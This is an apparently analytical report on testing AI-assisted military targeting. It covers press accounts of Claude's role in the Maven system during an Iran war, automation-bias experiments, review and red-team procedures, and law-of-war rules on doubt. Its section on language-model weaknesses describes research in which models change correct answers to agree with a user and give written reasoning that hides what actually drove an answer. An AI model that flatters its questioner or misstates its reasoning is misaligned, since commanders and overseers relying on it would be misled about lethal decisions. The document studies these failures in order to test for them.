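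The display should also show how much the people who supply the scores disagree. In Deng and Jiang's example, the ten evaluators rated the flexibility of one option anywhere from "very poor" to "very good". With all the criteria combined, that option's rating ranged from 0.63 to 0.92 and the next option's from 0.53 to 0.85. The method then reduced these overlapping ranges to single scores of 0.779 and 0.689, which look clearly different.

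### What is known about Claude in Maven

Press reports since March 2026 have said that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ranked targets in Iran. The claim comes from *The Washington Post*, which attributed it to two people. The newspaper reported that "Maven, powered by Claude" suggested hundreds of targets and prioritised them by importance, in a sentence reproduced by the blogger Reece (2026). According to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), the Pentagon did not immediately respond to the newspaper, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment.

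That sentence describes the combined system, so it would be true whether Claude ranked the targets or older software ranked them and Claude only summarised the list.

Later accounts dropped the distinction. Military Times states that Maven uses Claude to rank targets "by strategic importance" and to draft legal justifications, but gives no source. The claim about legal work resembles a report in *The Guardian*, but The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarizes that report as saying that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

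Citing Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) disputes the simpler account that Claude directly recommends targets, and reports that Claude instead helps Maven's other parts work together. It adds that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any large language model. This account relies largely on one journalist, and the age of the other parts doesn't rule out a new role for Claude in ranking.

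CSIS says language models in Maven let users ask questions in ordinary language and find patterns in thousands of detections. The ranking it describes is of the aircraft and other forces available for a strike, not of the targets. But it also lists a tool that lets users build their own functions on top of a language model, so a unit could have built one that ranks targets without outsiders knowing.

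Official statements don't settle what role Claude played. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets, but it does not quote them as naming Claude. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted in March that the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using the model. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab school strike, but that the use did not violate company policy because a human makes the final decision, according to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026). If the supplier can't find out how its model contributed to a strike, only the military can check how well the model performed.

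It is fairly likely that a system containing Claude produced a ranked list, but there is no firm evidence that Claude determined the order. An investigator should ask which component assigned each rank and whether Maven stored the model's instructions and outputs. The component that assigns ranks may also have changed since the first strikes. Hours before the war began, President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's technology. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but that it was unclear which of them, if any, would run in Maven. Test results for Claude would not apply to a replacement.

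### Four weaknesses to test for

Reviewers can inspect the weights a formula gives each factor, but a language model has no such list of weights. It can rank targets and give a fluent reason for the ranking without applying any fixed rule. Research on other tasks suggests four things to test. Most of the models in these studies are now old, so the rates reported are probably out of date.

A ranking may change when someone rewords the question. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to recommend actions in a simulated crisis. All five gave substantively different answers from one run to the next. For most of them, rewording the question without changing its meaning could cause more variation than the models' built-in randomness. Asking for an explanation may reduce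 the variation, as it did in the test of probability words described earlier. A tester could submit the same 30 files 20 times, rewording the question and reordering the sites each time, and count how often the top five change.

Language models' stated confidence is another weak point. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) put very hard academic questions to leading models, which got few of them right but usually stated high confidence. The researchers had selected questions that earlier models failed, so the result exaggerates the problem. A tester can compare confidence with outcomes only on targeting questions that have answers, such as how long a damaged plant took to reopen. Good calibration on those questions would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that "90% sure that this target is the most important" means anything.

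A model may also change its answer to agree with the person asking. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions, and the models changed their answers in 58% of cases. Most changes were from a wrong answer to a right one, but in about 15% of all cases the model changed to a wrong answer. A commander who asks "Isn't B the priority?" may therefore mistake the model's agreement for independent support. To test for this, staff can submit each file twice, once with a neutral question and once with a sentence giving the commander's preference. If the preferred target comes first in 10 of 40 neutral runs and in 24 of the 40 runs that state the preference, stating it has probably changed the ranking.

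The model's explanation may leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Similarly, a model might rank a site first because it came first in the file, but give fuel supplies as the reason.

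Changing the file can show whether the model's explanation reflects how it ranked the targets, which reading the explanation alone can't. If the model says that target A matters because it has no substitute, the tester adds a substitute to the file and checks whether A's rank falls. The tester also changes details that the explanation doesn't mention, such as the site's name or its place in the file, and checks that A's rank stays the same. An explanation that passes both tests may match the model's reasoning but still be wrong about the enemy. Joshi, quoted in Defense One, sees no "causal mechanism" linking the targets in the Iran campaign to the aims of the war. An explanation of why a target matters has to state that link specifically enough that someone could later show it to be wrong.

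### Where a language model could help

The best argument for language models is that they can read every report on a site, in several languages, in minutes. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. At Minab, a model with access to both the old database entry and the evidence of a school might have connected them.

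A tester can check whether a language model finds the important facts in a file by taking 200 old files and inserting one such fact on a random page in 100 of them. The tester should report how many of the inserted facts the model found and how many facts it invented in the other 100 files. The model should give a page reference for each fact so that an analyst can check it in seconds.

A model may find two facts without flagging that they conflict, so spotting contradictions needs a separate test. Some test files should contain an obvious conflict, such as "naval facility" and "primary school" at the same address, and others a conflict that takes some inference, such as a depot that supposedly supplies a unit which left the province a year ago. Files with harmless differences, such as two spellings of one street, would show how many false alarms analysts can expect. The model's results should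 be compared with those of analysts who have the same files and a realistic amount of time, since in practice the files may otherwise go unread.

The claim that a model can judge strategic importance is the hardest to test. Past wars are weak test cases because the model's training data probably includes how they ended. If a tester asks it to rank German industries as of March 1943, it may put oil first because historians do. It may recognise the war even if the tester changes the names. In a fairer test, the model would make dated predictions about future events, such as when a shortage should appear after a factory closes, and testers would later score them alongside analysts' predictions. Until someone has run such a test, a force could limit the model to finding facts and conflicts, and leave the ranking to a formula whose weights a named commander has chosen.

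## Testing the reviewer together with the machine

Testing a classifier shows how many mistakes it makes, but not how many a reviewer will catch. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

In an invented example, software nominates 1,000 sites, and 100 of the nominations are wrong. One reviewer has a recent picture of every site and rejects 70 of the wrong nominations, along with 45 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 885 nominations, of which 30, or 3.4%, are wrong. Another reviewer has only the software's summary and rejects 5 wrong nominations and 45 right ones. After those 50 rejections, 95 of the remaining 950 nominations are wrong, so the error rate is still 10%.

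### What a reviewer needs

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. The human in charge watches the video, sees no weapon and prevents any harm. This check works because the video contains information that the flag doesn't. A reviewer who had only the word "threat" and a score could do little except agree or guess.

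The reviewer also needs time to open the video and the competence to interpret it. For Harrow Yard, that means knowing how a missile transporter differs from a crane truck and when the classifier tends to confuse them. Finally, the reviewer must be free to refuse. A refusal has to stop the nomination and mustn't damage the reviewer's career. Wood and Rebera point out that putting a person in the loop guarantees none of this, since the person may not understand the system, may be unable to monitor every step, or may be too slow to intervene.

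Some outputs are harder to review than others. Pfaff notes that an operator can check the label "tank" against the sensor data, but can't know in advance whether an AI-written plan will work. A target's rank is as hard to check as a plan.

A reviewer can go wrong by trusting the software too much or too little. Too much trust, or automation bias, can lead the reviewer to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag old records may have made errors of omission. Too little trust, or algorithm aversion, can lead the reviewer to reject the machine's advice even though it is right or more reliable than the alternative.

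### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report the largest experiment on these errors in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds.

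In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, whether they attributed it to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training.

Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. If the advice was right half the time, it disagreed with the first answer in about half the rounds, however skilled the participant was. Assuming that participants didn't switch when the advice agreed with them, they therefore followed a little under half of the advice that contradicted them.

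Switching depended on the participant's background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate of switching on AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgement among people who know more.

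The switching rate alone can't establish that, because switching is an improvement when the advice is right. Someone who rarely switches may be a good judge or just stubborn. Better evidence is that, among participants who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

Self-confidence mattered too. People who got every practice round right changed their answers on AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and more obscured pictures, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

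Participants averaged only 53% in practice when choosing between two answers, so many were close to guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as well tested. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what makes people change their minds than of how often they are wrong to do so.

### The West Point comparison

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a participant could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

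| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Counted trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all counted trials, including those with right advice. The 8.3% and 18.2% cover only trials with wrong advice and are adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. A reviewing officer should use the second pair to estimate how many of a machine's mistakes will get through. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the comparison group.

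The figures for rejecting right advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues say they counted trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice in four-ninths of those rounds would give about 524 trials with advice. That is close to the 516 counted, so the count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the first answer. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected right advice.

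The size of the result supports this suspicion. If the advice was correct in about half of the 516 trials, 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down almost nine in ten pieces of correct advice, which is hard to believe unless most of them already had the right answer. Algorithm aversion may still be common in both groups, but the 44–45% figure is poor evidence of how common.

The same counting problem would make the 8.3% and 18.2% too low for participants whose first answer was right, because wrong advice that matched a participant's own mistake would count as rejected.

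It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, but say they can't prove it. Cadets averaged 77% in the practice rounds, against 52% for the comparison group, so they had more reason to trust their own answers. The statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores and AI background, but neither predicted errors on its own.

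Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-placed confidence, but the researchers had randomised the description and the adviser's accuracy separately, so one was no guide to the other. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing that they couldn't check. Officers may respond similarly when a supplier calls its software extensively tested, whether or not the tests covered their conditions.

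The participants were students answering a survey, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The cadets took part for bonus points worth 0.1% of a course. The comparison group answered in 2022, before chatbots were widely used, and the cadets answered three years later. The design could measure only errors of commission, because participants without advice had no chance to change their answers. Nobody pressed participants to approve targets, so the experiment doesn't test the freedom to refuse.

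### Experts, time pressure and explanations

Medical experiments are a closer comparison in one respect, because they test experts on the kind of work they normally do. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI program's estimate beside them. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The program was real, and it was less accurate on some images because they differed from its training data.

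The AI reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But some genetic tests require at least 25% tumour cells, so it also matters whether an estimate falls on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 aided judgements, an expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. A force that measured only average error could likewise miss that its software was making approve-or-refuse decisions less reliable.

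The 38 harmful changes were about 7% of all aided judgements. Some may have had nothing to do with the AI, since experts don't always give the same answer twice, and no group repeated the task without the AI. The countdown did not make harmful changes more frequent (there were 19 in each condition), but the average error in those cases was larger, at 28 points compared with 19 without the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues also found that experts relied on the AI more when time was short. Time pressure increased reliance in some earlier experiments and reduced it in others, so a force needs to test its own reviewers on its own task.

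Workload is a related problem. According to Rosbach and colleagues, most research links automation bias to doing several tasks at once, but it also occurs when people do only one, perhaps because the machine's output is hard to verify. A reviewer who must open four programs to check one database entry may accept the entry even when they have no other work.

Many developers hope that explanations will help. In the pathology experiment, the display included example images and marked the cells that the program had detected, and experts still adopted wrong estimates. The experiment had no version without explanations, so it can't show whether they helped. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake. Studies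 of experts doing realistic work found weaker evidence of bias or none, which fits the West Point cadets' better results.

A review that Kahn and colleagues cite concludes that the most effective designs get people to question the output and verify it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For Harrow Yard, the explanation "matches known depot activity" gives the reviewer nothing to check, whereas they can check "six vehicles, each with four axles, in Monday's picture" by counting axles.

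Better software may also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. If the software is wrong once in 200 cases, a reviewer may go days without seeing a mistake and may stop looking for one.

### The Vincennes and the Kabul strike

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed a slow aircraft climbing in a civilian air corridor. The crew concluded that the plane was flying at a fighter's speed and descending to attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* adds that crew members reported an identification signal associated with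 Iranian F-14 fighters, while the recorded data showed a different signal throughout.

Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion and write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. The newspaper account of the official inquiry supports a narrower claim, that the system had the right speed and altitude and the crew misread them. Misreading a machine's data is different from distrusting the machine. The inquiry suggested that "stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The ship was also fighting Iranian patrol boats at the time.

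The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Correct information on a display did not prevent the mistake, because people under attack were giving him a different account of it. A tester should therefore check what the approving officer believes the data show, as well as what is on the screen.

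In the Kabul strike of 29 August 2021, people interpreted ambiguous evidence as support for a suspicion. Three days after an Islamic State bomber killed US troops and Afghan civilians at the city's airport, American forces had intelligence that the group was planning another attack and might use a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one for about eight hours, then destroyed it with a drone missile. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

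The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found that confirmation bias had contributed to the mistake, along with execution errors and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to see new evidence as support for what one already believes. Ahmadi's stops and the containers he loaded seemed to fit the suspicion, but they also fit an ordinary working day. White Corollas are common in Kabul, so the car was weak evidence.

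An invented calculation shows how a suspicion can grow on such evidence. A team starts with a 10% probability that a driver is an attacker, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then sees four things that an aid worker would do as often as an attacker. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability should stay at 10%. If the team treats each one as twice as likely for an attacker, the odds become

(1 ÷ 9) × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ÷ 9

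or a probability of 64%. More observers would not help if they all received the same story along with the video. Public accounts don't blame AI for the Kabul mistake, but a classifier's label could supply the first suspicion just as an intelligence report did.

### How long 1,000 reviews take

If each review takes 30 minutes, 1,000 nominations take 500 person-hours, or 25 hours for each member of a team of 20. One Israeli officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked. At that rate, 1,000 nominations take under six person-hours, or about 17 minutes for each team member.

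A commander can also start from the number of reviewers available. Twenty reviewers working 12 hours have 240 person-hours, enough for 480 half-hour reviews. To review all 1,000 nominations in that shift, the commander needs 42 reviewers, and twice as many if two people must examine each case separately. With only 20 reviewers, the commander has to wait, accept fewer nominations, or cut the average review to about 14 minutes.

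Some cases need much less than half an hour. If reviewers can reject 400 of the 1,000 in two minutes each because the pictures are too old, and spend half an hour on each of the other 600, the total falls to about 313 person-hours. Quick rejections carry some risk, because a rejected site might hold a missile that is about to be fired.

The 30 minutes is an assumption until somebody tests it. A tester could give reviewers the same mix of right and wrong nominations under time limits of 20 seconds, three minutes and 30 minutes, assigning cases to the limits at random. If reviewers catch 20% of the mistakes in 20 seconds, 65% in three minutes and 70% in 30 minutes (invented figures), three minutes may be enough for most cases. The test should last a full shift. Wood and Rebera describe judgement as a finite resource, and a reviewer's accuracy on the first ten files may be a poor guide to their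 accuracy on the two-hundredth.

### Judging before seeing the score

One way to reduce the machine's influence is to have reviewers record their own judgement before seeing its result. The reviewer of Harrow Yard would get the pictures, their dates and a map, without the label or the 0.82. The reviewer would write down what the pictures show and how likely it is that the vehicles are transporters, then see the classifier's result and answer again. The software would keep both answers and ask for a reason if they differed.

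Participants in both aircraft experiments gave a first answer before they saw any advice, and some still followed wrong advice, so answering first doesn't eliminate automation bias. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so they didn't measure how much answering first helps. Its surest benefit is a record of the reviewer's answers before and after the advice. If a reviewer changes 60 answers in a month to match the software, someone can check how many of the changes were improvements.

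Reviewers who know that the software nominated a site already have a hint that it is a target. Staff can weaken this hint by mixing in similar sites that the software did not nominate. The extra cases take time to review, but they show whether reviewers would recognise a target that the software had missed.

### Planting known errors

Airport security staff face a similar problem, since real weapons in luggage are rare. Some airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, to keep screeners alert and measure how many they find. A force could similarly mix nominations it knows to be wrong with the real ones.

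Suppose staff plant 50 errors among 1,000 real nominations and reviewers catch 40. The estimated catch rate is 80%, and the true rate is probably between about 66% and 90%. Reviewing the planted cases takes 25 person-hours at half an hour each. The planted errors should resemble mistakes that have happened before, such as an old depot entry for a building that is now a school, a copied report that looks like independent support, or a correct label attached to the wrong coordinates.

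Some planted cases should test for omissions. Staff could remove the warning that normally appears beside an expired record and see whether reviewers notice the date. Other cases should test for aversion by giving a real, well-documented target a low score. Reviewers who reject everything would catch every planted error, so the tester must also report how many correct nominations they rejected.

A planted error must never lead to an attack, so staff should run planted cases in a training copy of the system where possible. If they use the live queue, a hidden mark must block each planted case at the approval step, and someone must test that block before the first case goes in. Staff should also tell reviewers that planted cases exist, but not which ones they are, so that no reviewer dismisses a real problem as a trick.

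### A reviewer whose job is to disprove

After the Kabul strike, Said recommended measures against confirmation bias, including a "red team" whose job is to challenge the belief behind a strike. A red team is a sensible response to the mistake he found, but his recommendation isn't evidence that it works.

A second review is more likely to work if the reviewer starts from the raw evidence. A person who hears "the suspect is loading explosives" will have trouble seeing water containers. Before reading the first reviewer's conclusion, the second reviewer should therefore write down at least one innocent explanation and what would distinguish it from the hostile one. In Kabul, an obvious question would have been where Ahmadi worked. The second reviewer also needs the authority to pause the nomination, and a supervisor who doesn't measure output by the number of approvals.

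Colleagues may come to dismiss objections from a reviewer whose job is to object. The tester can check whether the role is worth the time by recording which planted errors the second reviewer catches after the first has missed them. If the first reviewer misses 15 of 50 planted errors and the second catches nine of those 15, only six go undetected. If the second catches only one, the force should change the role or use the hours elsewhere.

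### What override rates can show

An override occurs when the reviewer rejects the software's recommendation. Overrides are easy to count, because the system already records approvals and refusals, but the count is easy to misread. In the example of 1,000 nominations, the reviewer who had only a summary overrode the software in 5% of cases without improving the list. A rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewers are inattentive.

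Planted errors help show whether a fall in overrides comes from better software or weaker checking. Suppose overrides fall from 8% to 2% after an update. If reviewers still catch 80% of the planted errors, the software has probably improved, but if they catch only 40%, they are probably checking less carefully. The force should also break the rates down by time spent, hour of the shift and type of target, and have another analyst examine a random sample of both approvals and overrides. It shouldn't set a target for the override rate, because reviewers can meet a quota by rejecting cases at random.

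To compare two review designs, a tester can randomly assign reviewers and cases to each and count how many wrong nominations the reviewers approve and how many right ones they reject. If reviewers approve 18% of the wrong nominations under one design and 8% under the other, roughly the gap between the two groups in the West Point study, the tester needs about 175 wrong nominations per design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester needs more if only a few reviewers judge all the cases, because one careless reviewer could then account for much of the result.

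## What the law requires when there is doubt

A reviewer who has checked the intelligence, the label and the rank must still decide whether the law allows an attack. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies whether or not software contributed to that decision. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

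### The treaty's rules

Under Article 52(2), an object must meet two conditions to be a military objective. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A missile transporter contributes by its nature, while the shed at Harrow Yard, the invented compound, would contribute mainly by its use, if soldiers kept missiles in it. A reviewer who confirms that the six vehicles outside are transporters has therefore not yet shown that the shed is a military objective.

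Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets two presumptions for cases of doubt. Article 50(1) requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as a house, a school or a place of worship. If there is doubt about whether such an object is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't.

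The presumption for objects applies only when someone has a doubt, and an officer who trusts a database entry listing a school as a naval facility has none. The wording also fits this case poorly, because it covers doubt about how a normally civilian building is being used, while the officer is wrong about what the building is.

Article 57 therefore matters more when a record is stale. It requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective. Because of this last duty, testers need to check that an alert raised after approval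 reaches someone who can still stop the strike.

When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military circumstances. What is feasible also depends on rank. A pilot can't order a new satellite image, but the headquarters that spent the previous month planning the attack probably could. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites commentators who conclude that the duty to gather information can extend to the highest levels of command.

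### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, as CERES, at the University of Copenhagen's law faculty, points out. But much of the protocol reflects customary law, which binds states without a treaty. According to Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, the United States accepts the duty of constant care as customary law and is also bound by the duties to verify targets and take feasible precautions.

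The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to state that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The 2023 revision instead describes a "legal duty to presume" that people and objects are protected "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives".

That is closer to the protocol, but the protocol's presumption applies whenever there is doubt, while the manual's stops applying once information points to a military objective. A ten-year-old database entry is information of that kind. The manual requires people to evaluate information in good faith, which should include checking its date, but it bases the judgement on the information they have at the time. Kumar contrasts this with Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, France and the Netherlands, which interpret the rules as requiring accurate intelligence about protected places before an attack.

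### How certain an attacker must be

A commander can almost never rule out every mistake, so hardly any attack would be lawful if any doubt triggered the presumption. Popular summaries sometimes state the rule that way, as when the University of Western Australia's *Six months into the US‑Iran war, will there be any accountability* refers to "any doubt about a site". Britain declared on ratification that the presumption for people applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information.

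Courts and military lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the same information in the same circumstances. An honest belief isn't enough if no reasonable commander would have shared it. The trial judges in the Galić case, at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, took a similar approach in 2003. They also held that in a criminal trial the prosecution must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. Because the accused also gets the benefit of the doubt, a commander who should have treated someone as a civilian may still escape conviction.

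The reasonable-commander standard doesn't specify how certain a commander must be that a target is military. On the most permissive view, the target only has to be more likely military than not. US rules of engagement have often required "reasonable certainty", which sounds much stricter, but they don't define it numerically. Other lawyers argue that the required certainty should depend on the stakes, with less needed when delay would expose people to an imminent attack and more when many civilians could die.

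These views can lead to different decisions about Tollgate House, the invented building that may be a command post. After two independent reports, analysts put the probability that it was one at 77%. That meets the more-likely-than-not standard but probably falls short of reasonable certainty, since almost one such building in four would be something else. Under a variable standard, the decision would depend on who else was in the house and what would happen if the force waited. The estimate fell to 46% after analysts found no vehicles outside overnight. At that point, even the most permissive view would rule out an attack.

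The variable standard is closest to how people handle serious risks elsewhere, and it works like setting a classifier's threshold according to how bad each kind of mistake would be. Its weakness is that the attacker estimates the stakes. A commander who badly wants to hit a target will tend to think it important, and under this standard that belief reduces the amount of evidence required.

No treaty sets a percentage for how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. A fixed minimum would be too strict for a launcher about to fire and too lax for an apartment block. Most intelligence also lacks a tested probability, so a commander would often have to invent a number to compare with it. A legal minimum such as 90% would encourage people to adjust the software until its scores passed.

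Even a high level of certainty allows many mistakes when a force attacks on a large scale. If it strikes 1,000 targets, each with a well-founded 95% probability of being military, about 50 will be civilian on average. Each decision might look reasonable to a court, which would normally examine one attack at a time. But a commander who knows the expected total has a strong reason to seek further checks. The duty of constant care, which covers operations as a whole, supports doing so.

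### Whether a classifier's score can remove doubt

Suppose an officer argues that a classifier gave a target 0.95, so no legally significant doubt remains. The argument depends on four premises.

The score has to be a true probability for the objects the force is examining. That requires calibration tests under similar conditions and at a similar base rate. Without them, a score of 0.95 might mean a probability of 75%, or far less.

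The label must also match the legal category. "Missile transporter" comes close, because such a vehicle is military by nature. "Linked to Hamas" is too broad, because it can include people who don't fight, and a building labelled "depot" may be a commercial warehouse. Even if a classifier always applied labels like these last two correctly, someone would still have to determine whether the person or building was a lawful target.

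The label must also be true at the time of the attack. If a classifier correctly identified the vehicles in a yard on Monday, that does not show who is there on Thursday.

Finally, the force must have made every feasible check worth making. Verification is a separate duty from reaching a sufficient level of belief, so a high score doesn't end it. If an analyst could look up an address in ten minutes and might find a school there, Article 57 requires the lookup even when the score is 0.95, provided the force has the time.

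All four premises could hold when a well-tested classifier and an independent sensor both identified a transporter on an open road a minute ago, but they rarely hold for a building on an old list. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* argues that a reasonable targeting decision depends on weighing source quality, remaining uncertainties and alternative explanations. A commander who receives only a label and a score can't weigh any of these.

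A classifier's score can more easily create doubt than remove it. If the classifier returns "unknown", or labels a building a school when the target file lists it as a barracks, the commander has a specific reason to check. A low score for a barracks may only be the result of bad weather, but ignoring it without checking the cause would be hard to defend.

The greatest danger may be that people stop making the legal judgement themselves. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, warn that automation bias can lead a person to passively approve the software's recommendations. The approving officer would still be legally responsible for verifying the target, even though nobody had done so.

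### Whether AI makes more checks compulsory

Software can also make verification faster, so checks that were once impracticable may become feasible. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) cites an argument that the duty of constant care includes trying to use new technology, including AI, to give attack planners more information.

Suppose a force has 1,000 buildings on its target list, 50 of them wrongly described, and an analyst needs ten minutes to compare one building with public maps and business listings. Checking them all takes about 167 person-hours, or more than eight hours for each of 20 analysts. If software does the comparison and flags 40 of the wrong entries and 48 of the right ones, the analysts need only about 15 person-hours to examine the flags, or 44 minutes each. A commander might persuade a court that eight hours was too long to wait,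 but would find it much harder to argue this about 44 minutes, especially if the commander's side had chosen when to start the war.

The duty would rise only if the force had the tool, had shown that it worked and had time to act on its warnings. An untested program that flagged half the list could delay a lawful attack without protecting anyone. A small army without such software wouldn't violate Article 57 just because a richer army owned it.

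This could give a force an incentive not to buy the tool, since its duties would be lighter without it. The duty of constant care may limit that incentive, because it applies well before any particular attack, but it probably doesn't oblige a state to buy a specific product. The law is clearer once the tool is installed. A force that uses software to propose targets, but switches off the software's checks to save time, would struggle to claim that the checks weren't feasible.

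Speed can also reduce verification. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that in the Minab school strike, AI moved faulty intelligence into operational decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. This assumes that the people involved would have used more time to check, which the public evidence can't establish. Even without that assumption, the speed raises a legal question. What verification is feasible depends on the circumstances at the time, but when planners have set the pace themselves, it is reasonable to ask whether military needs justified it.

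### Where importance enters the legal judgement

A commander has to estimate a target's strategic importance to apply the law. Article 52(2) requires a definite military advantage. The rule of proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57, prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The articles give no formula for either. The rule applies only to harm that accompanies an attack on a military objective, so no advantage justifies deliberately attacking a school that is serving only as a school.

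An inflated importance score can therefore make an unlawful attack look lawful. Suppose a program gives Carrow Works, the invented fuse factory, a score of 90 because it makes half the enemy's fuses. Planners expect ten civilian deaths and judge them proportionate to such a large advantage. But if the enemy has 1,500 fuses in store and the works would reopen in three months, the enemy's army would never run short. The advantage might then be only that the enemy uses up some of its reserve, and the same ten deaths could well be excessive.

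The legal test is the advantage that a reasonable commander would have anticipated, so an honest overestimate doesn't automatically make an attack unlawful. But a commander who relied on a score of 90 without knowing what it measured would struggle to show that the expectation was reasonable.

Ranking also favours overestimates. If 100 sites all have a true importance of 50, and a program scores half of them ten points too high and half ten points too low, staff who take the top 50 will choose only sites it overrated. The scores that reach a lawyer may therefore be too high on average, even if errors across the full list cancel out. A tester can check for this by having analysts rescore a sample of chosen and rejected sites without seeing the original scores.

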